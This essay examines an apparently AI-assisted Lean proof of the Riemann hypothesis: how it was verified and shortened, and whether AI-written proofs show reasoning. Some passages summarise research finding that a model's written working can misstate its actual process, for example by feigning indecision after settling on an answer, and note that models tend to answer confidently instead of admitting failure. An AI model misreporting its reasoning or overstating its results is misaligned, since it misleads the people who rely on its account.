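According to this account, the human chose the problem, the earlier work to imitate and where to look, while the model supplied at least one decisive idea and most of the technical mathematics. The account comes from an Anthropic employee, who says he paraphrased some parts from a summary by Claude.

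An earlier attempt, in which Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, offers a rough comparison. Claude failed, but the attempt produced the August theorem that more than two-thirds of the important zeros have real part 1/2. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which lists Claude as its author, takes its information about primes from earlier work by Hugh Montgomery. Alpöge used an internal model in the autumn, so the difference between the earlier failure and the later success could be due to his guidance, a better model or both.

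### Certified in about a day

Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably longer than all the Lean code that people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Yet on 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in it (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

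They worked through four questions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, traces the questions to a blog post that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

| Question | Answer on 21 November |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Yes: it was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
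| Does the code compile? | Yes: dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes: two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Valid: Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first answer took the least work because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not have adjusted it to suit their proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then s has real part 1/2.

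Alpöge's release included its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which people had to read from scratch. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The statements apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. This restriction matters because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

The fourth question had become more pressing since July, when a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers. This time the checkers included con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. The checkers also read an exported copy of the proof, so no program hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

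*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the independent kernel nanoda ran in only 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. No checker rejected anything, but older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not process one kind of definition, and lean4lean hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 files until Sutherland raised it.

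### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it. They can do so because the check needs only a correct statement and reliable checkers, and nobody has to know why the theorem is true. Alpöge himself wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

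On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. People could trust Alpöge's proof without being able to read it, but they could not yet trust Masullo's.

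In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the Riemann proof last of three results from that day by how well people had "digested" them. First was a readable proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that an ideal fluid can develop a singularity without an external force. Second was Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper on the same question for the full Navier–Stokes equations, which had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly.

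Explanations will need their own checks. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof, but it will recur whenever a person explains what the code does. Many people want such explanations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

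### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version they had written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, both of which prove the same five theorems as the original. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

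| | First version | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 November | 25 November |
| Lines | 17,374,215 | About 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |

The first version has about 229 times as many lines as the compact edition. Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead of just deleting parts of it, so this ratio doesn't show how much of the original was unnecessary. Line counts also depend on layout, as the fourfold difference between the two new editions shows. Even so, the original length came mainly from how Alpöge and Claude produced the proof and had little to do with the difficulty of the theorem.

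In the announcement, Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

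Both versions have to prove every theorem they use that is not already in Mathlib, including results that a paper would cite in one line. Much of the code may therefore be known mathematics. But the compact edition meets the same requirement in 76,000 lines, so the proof cannot need very much of that background in full.

Within hours of the first version's release, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof contained "all number theory produced in the last 50 years", and Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Some of the machinery they saw in that version may have been unnecessary.

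### Which parts look new

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it.

1. The hard estimate is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. It shows that they stay below roughly x to the power 1/2 throughout windows such as the one from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that such windows occur arbitrarily far out.
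2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums swing by about x to the power 0.6. For x = 10¹², that is about 16 million, compared with one million for the power 1/2. Far enough out, the swings would break the limit, so no zero has a real part above 1/2.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6. That leaves only 1/2.

The second and third steps use standard methods. The first combines the chains of theta lifts with Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of equations, and with bounds of the kind used in Iwasawa theory. All three subjects are established, but Alpöge presents the use of √X theta lifts in a row as the surprise. This is the best candidate for a new technique, although nobody has yet published a search for earlier uses of it.

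Human accounts of the proof are still least detailed at this point. In a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, but he only reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The guide also lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which is a first step towards separating old material from new.

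*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that draws on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. The derivation needs the sums only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and it takes one of its tools, the quadratic large sieve, from existing number theory. It still uses repeated theta lifts, which suggests that they are not just a leftover from the 17 million lines. The paper, dated 2 December, does not prove the arithmetic bound at the centre of the argument, so mathematicians still rely on the Lean check for that part.

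## Does recombining known lemmas count as reasoning?

Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to consist largely of established mathematics, and sceptics can cite this as evidence that the models do not reason. Their argument has two premises:

1. Every step of these proofs traces back to known results.
2. Putting known results together is not reasoning.

Therefore, the proofs show no reasoning.

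Few critics state this view so bluntly. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote its best-known earlier version, a 2021 description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of text without reference to meaning. That description was of much weaker models. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he considers an amazing use of brute force.

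Others accept only part of the argument. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an August 2026 essay on Bruce Schneier's website, calls AI very strong at "searching and recombining existing ideas" and weak at building new theory. But it counts choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that recombination involves no reasoning.

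### Is every step already known?

The answer depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a single inference, such as adding the same number to both sides of an equation, the premise is true of every valid proof, including all human ones. If a step is a lemma or a construction, the premise is a much stronger claim and may be false. Alon and colleagues found no earlier use of the devices that connect the known parts of the unit distance proof, and the AI survey of OpenAI's October release reported many more devices without a known precedent.

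A single new technique in a proof refutes the claim that every step is known. A sceptic can reply that an earlier source exists but nobody has found it yet. This reply is reasonable in any particular case, since such a source did exist for Erdős problem 1089. But a sceptic who gives the same reply no matter what a search finds has made the claim impossible to test.

Many AI proofs therefore do mostly recombine known results, but nobody has shown that all of them do. Most of the disagreement is about whether a proof that only recombines known results could still show reasoning.

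### Human mathematicians recombine too

Lebesgue's proof about primes of the form 4k + 3 combined two known ingredients with one small adjustment. If combining known results is never reasoning, then very little of his proof, or of most published mathematics, counts as reasoning. A sceptic can accept this, but then a lack of "reasoning" in this sense no longer distinguishes the models from people.

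The philosopher Margaret Boden separates creativity into three kinds: combining familiar ideas, exploring what an established style allows, and transforming the style itself. Asperti and colleagues adopt her general definition of creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and think it is hard to deny that language models sometimes have such ideas. The complaint that AI has built no new theory is mainly about transformation, which very few human mathematicians achieve either. Nobody concludes that the other mathematicians do not reason.

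People can assemble known results without reasoning, as the sceptic says, for instance by copying a list of lemmas from a textbook. The reasoning lies in fitting the lemmas together so that each one's conclusion supplies what the next one assumes. A valid recombination that reaches a new conclusion therefore shows reasoning in the product sense. Whether it shows reasoning in the process sense depends on how the system chose and combined the lemmas, and knowing where they came from does not show how it did so.

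### The counting argument

Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas from a library of 100,000, about a third of the size of Mathlib. The number of possible sets is

(100,000 × 99,999 × … × 99,991) / (10 × 9 × … × 1) ≈ 3 × 10⁴³.

A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need almost 10²⁷ years to try them all, which counts against literal brute force. A model that regularly finds working combinations also cannot be choosing at random, so something must be guiding its selection.

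The figure exaggerates the difficulty, because many different sets of lemmas may lead to a proof and a prover doesn't have to choose all ten at once. If it could tell after each choice whether it was on the right track, it would need at most 10 × 100,000 tests, or one million. But most of that reduction would come from the prover's ability to judge its choices, which still needs explaining.

The sceptic's best reply is that learned similarity could guide the choice of lemmas. Training on millions of pages of mathematics may teach a model which lemmas tend to appear with which problems, much as a shop's software learns which products people buy together. If this narrowed the library to 20 plausible lemmas, only 184,756 sets of ten would remain. The counting argument therefore shows that something guides the choice, but it can't establish that this guidance is reasoning.

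Similarity explains how a model picks candidate lemmas better than it explains how those lemmas come to fit the proof. In its failed proof about shareholders in First Proof, ChatGPT cited two lemmas of exactly the form it needed, but the papers it cited contain neither. Similarity alone might produce that kind of error, whereas in a proof that Lean accepts, every step has to be valid. Similarity between words isn't enough to explain the proofs either, since some models still proved theorems of arithmetic after Li had scrambled all the names.

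The unit distance proof can support either side. Infinite class field towers rarely appear in work on points in a plane, so a model that chose its tools by topic would probably not have tried them. But Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which number theorists routinely generalise to larger fields, so a model relying on similarities learned in training might still have found the towers.

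People also rely on learned similarity. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe how experienced mathematicians judge the "smell" of an argument before checking its steps. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) calls the contrast between statistics and rule-following "way too generic" for the question of how language models do mathematics. A system can use associations to suggest a step and deduction to test it, and whether a model does both depends on how it works.

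### What a model's written working can show

For some of its proofs, OpenAI has published only summaries of the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. A source or strategy that appears in a summary is useful evidence, but its absence shows very little, because the editing may have removed it. Editing can also cut false starts, which makes a long search look like a tidy deduction.

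Even complete working may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. Researchers call the working "faithful" if it does. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests of faithfulness that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023.

| Test | What the experimenters do | Result if the answer depends on the working |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Ask for the answer without the working | The answer often changes |
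| Added mistakes | Insert an error into the working | The answer often changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the working but keep its meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replace the working with meaningless tokens | The answer often changes |

Tests like these are necessary because correct working does not show that a model reasoned step by step. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain could be either real step-by-step work or an explanation made up afterwards. Suppose a model writes (2 + 3) × 4 = 5 × 4 = 20. It may have used the middle expression to get 20, or it may have gone straight from the first expression to the answer. Researchers can check by changing the middle expression to 6 × 4 and letting the model continue. The model will answer 24 if it works step by step, but still answer 20 if it ignores its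 own working.

Several results suggest that working can be misleading:

- *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models made illogical leaps on problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition, and still reached correct answers. It also describes a model whose account of how it added 36 and 59 differed from its internal method. These were older models.
- *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tries to read a model's final answer from its internal state partway through the working. Sometimes the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing as if it were undecided.
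- *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) altered the conditions under which a model solved one competition-style problem. The overall measure of unfaithfulness rose from 0.047 to as much as 0.215, although the visible derivation stayed valid and had the same number of steps.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that a model's working tends to be faithful when the model needs it in order to do well. *Reasoning Theater* and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also find that difficulty matters. The latter inserts errors into the working and tracks how they affect what follows. Most likely, models often don't need their working on easy problems but do depend on it for hard ones.

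A model is very unlikely to have worked out a research proof before it starts to write, because the problem is too hard, so the written working probably matters. This is an inference from much easier problems. None of these experiments tested a proof like the one for unit distances, and outsiders cannot run them on an unreleased model. OpenAI could, for example, insert an error just after the pigeonhole step and see whether its model detects it.

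For reasoning in the process sense, a system has to use the steps in its working, but the working doesn't have to accurately describe how the system reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat working as an "externalized computational state", like the carried digits in a long multiplication. You need those digits to get the answer, even if you would explain your method differently afterwards.

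Tanswell and Berg discuss a stricter standard held by some philosophers, that a proof is a report of a planned activity. On this view, a model that writes "we need to show" is only imitating mathematics, because it has no plan. They have some sympathy for this view but worry that it could rule out every possible AI by definition. A model may also have a plan, since Arul Shankar's description of the unit distance model's working sounds much like forming one and carrying it out.

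### Kripke, Wittgenstein and the rule for addition

Tanswell and Berg's main argument, about whether people can rely on proofs that language models write, adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's later work. In the puzzle, an operation called "quus" gives the same result as "plus" until the total passes an enormous number that nobody has ever reached, and a different result after that. Every sum that anyone has ever done fits both rules, so nobody can tell from past sums alone which rule a person has been following.

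The argument about language models goes as follows.

1. A model learns from a finite number of examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
3. A model that has been right so far may therefore be using a concept that differs from ours in some case nobody has tested. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.
4. A good record can make such a deviation very unlikely but can't rule it out.
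5. Mathematical justification requires more than high probability.
6. So a proof from a language model cannot provide it, however reliable the model becomes.

The Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for prime numbers, illustrates the fifth step. In each round, a number that isn't prime has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing. The chance that it passes 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion. That may well be lower than the chance of an error in a long human proof, but mathematicians do not count passing the test as a proof that the number is prime.

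One objection is that people also learn addition from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows deviations from the rule to be rare and easy to correct. They compare language models to an alien intelligence that already behaves strangely. Klowden and Tao give a supporting example of an AI that asserts that all odd numbers are prime. But the models learned from human mathematics, and the known errors in the best recent proofs are familiar ones, such as wrong signs and missing lemmas. These errors give little sign of a hidden deviation, though one is possible.

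A stronger reply is that mathematicians don't have to rely on the model's record, because they can check the proof. Timothy Chow argues in Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on Lean's forum, that an argument's origin shouldn't matter once people have properly vetted it. Tanswell and Berg reply that people are bad at watching for rare mistakes, especially in polished text, and that referees have learned to spot the mistakes humans make. They call this the "reverse centaur" problem, because the machine does the creative work while the human looks for errors. This is a serious practical concern for hundreds of unformalised manuscripts, but it doesn't show that nine specialists who worked through the unit distance proof lacked a mathematical justification for believing it.

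Lean provides a more direct answer. If a model's idea of addition went wrong on line 1,389, the kernel would reject that line, because it applies its own rules. Tanswell and Berg object that a model may translate an informal proof into Lean incorrectly. This matters if the model wrote the formal statement, or if people want to know whether the informal proof is right. It matters much less when people wrote the formal statement beforehand, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis. The model can then use strange concepts, provided that the finished proof passes.

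In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2025) similarly argue that a checker that automates human forms of proof-checking can give people a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experiment), even if the model is opaque and nobody can read the proof. Tanswell and Berg would still object that someone can subvert a machine, and the false Collatz disproof shows that this worry is realistic. It also applies to some degree to every computer-assisted proof, including the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians now accept.

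It is possible to check a theorem without checking the written argument for it. DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal proof justifies an informal one only if the two correspond.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) want a proof to be intelligible and shareable, so that readers can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. This standard is compatible with knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it also requires understanding, which a Lean check does not provide.

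Even if the argument from Kripke succeeded, it would not show that models don't reason. Tanswell and Berg ask what a model's readers are entitled to believe, and they say explicitly that they are not asking whether the model can follow a rule. A person might reason perfectly and still give you no grounds for trusting the result, for instance if you had never met them and could not follow their argument.

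### What human proving leaves behind

In the same forum thread, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians produce more than the final text when they prove a result. They try strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from failed attempts. Much of what they learn stays with them as experience, but some of it reaches readers through the order of the argument or a change of notation. An AI proof can pass every check without conveying any of this experience.

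Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses the term "natural friction" for signs of which part of a proof the author found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. These signs help readers see where to slow down, but AI writing often removes them. Tao adds that current tools are opaque about how they solved a problem. Klowden and Tao warn that a model trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which are valid but offer little insight. The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that much of a proof's value lies in the methods and connections it carries beyond the theorem, as Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*.

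Eric Vergo replied to Tao in the thread that AI systems can leave a fuller record than people do, because software can store every failed attempt, whereas "chalkboards get erased". Tao said this matched his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than its final results. Chow warned that publishing every misstep would clutter a paper. A company could avoid this by putting the record in a separate file.

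A polished proof that shows no working is weak evidence that the model didn't reason, because the company may have withheld the working. But the lack of a record makes it much harder to argue that the model reasoned, and readers lose most of what they could have learned from the search for the proof.

### What an error shows

A withdrawn proof shows no reasoning in the product sense, because its steps do not form a valid argument. The system may still have been reasoning when it produced the proof. Nobody doubts that Edward Nelson and Andrew Wiles were reasoning when they wrote proofs that turned out to be flawed. In 2011 Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. According to Klowden and Tao, he readily accepted that his argument had a subtle flaw and withdrew the claim. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a gap.

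Errors are also common in published human work. Klowden and Tao describe minor and major mistakes in the literature, some corrected by their authors and others just known to specialists. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects problems even in some well-known and closely scrutinised proofs. Tanswell and Berg mention the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. Mathematicians involved in the classification believe its proof contains many errors, but that experts could fix them all without much new mathematics.

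An error is evidence against reasoning only if a system that doesn't reason is more likely to make it than one that does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system that reasons gets 5% of proofs wrong and a pattern-matcher gets 50% wrong. One wrong proof then favours the pattern-matcher by a factor of 10. Each correct proof favours the reasoning system by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so four correct proofs together favour it by a factor of about 13, which outweighs the error.

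This calculation is only fair if it includes the failures that companies filter out before publication. Most of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, for example, were wrong. Most mathematicians would also fail on most of those problems, but they would usually know they had failed. Tanswell and Berg note that models tend to give an answer where a person would admit to being stuck. This tendency is a better reason for doubt than any single mistake, though it may be weakening. In First Proof's October round, which penalised wrong answers, one system declined to answer half of the problems.

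The kind of error also matters. Tanswell and Berg quote a 2023 study in which Konstantine Arkoudas distinguished careless slips from mistakes that GPT-4 repeated under questioning. He took the repeated mistakes as a sign that the model lacked basic logical concepts. A wrong sign in a long calculation looks like a slip, but citing a paper for all of the hard part of a problem is more worrying, because it suggests that the model did not recognise what it had to prove.

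Testing how a system responds to correction would be even more informative. Someone at OpenAI could show its model the wrong sign in the eightfolds manuscript, without mentioning the withdrawals, and ask which other results in the release no longer hold. To answer correctly, the model would have to work out that the error also undermines the two K3 papers but nothing else in the release.
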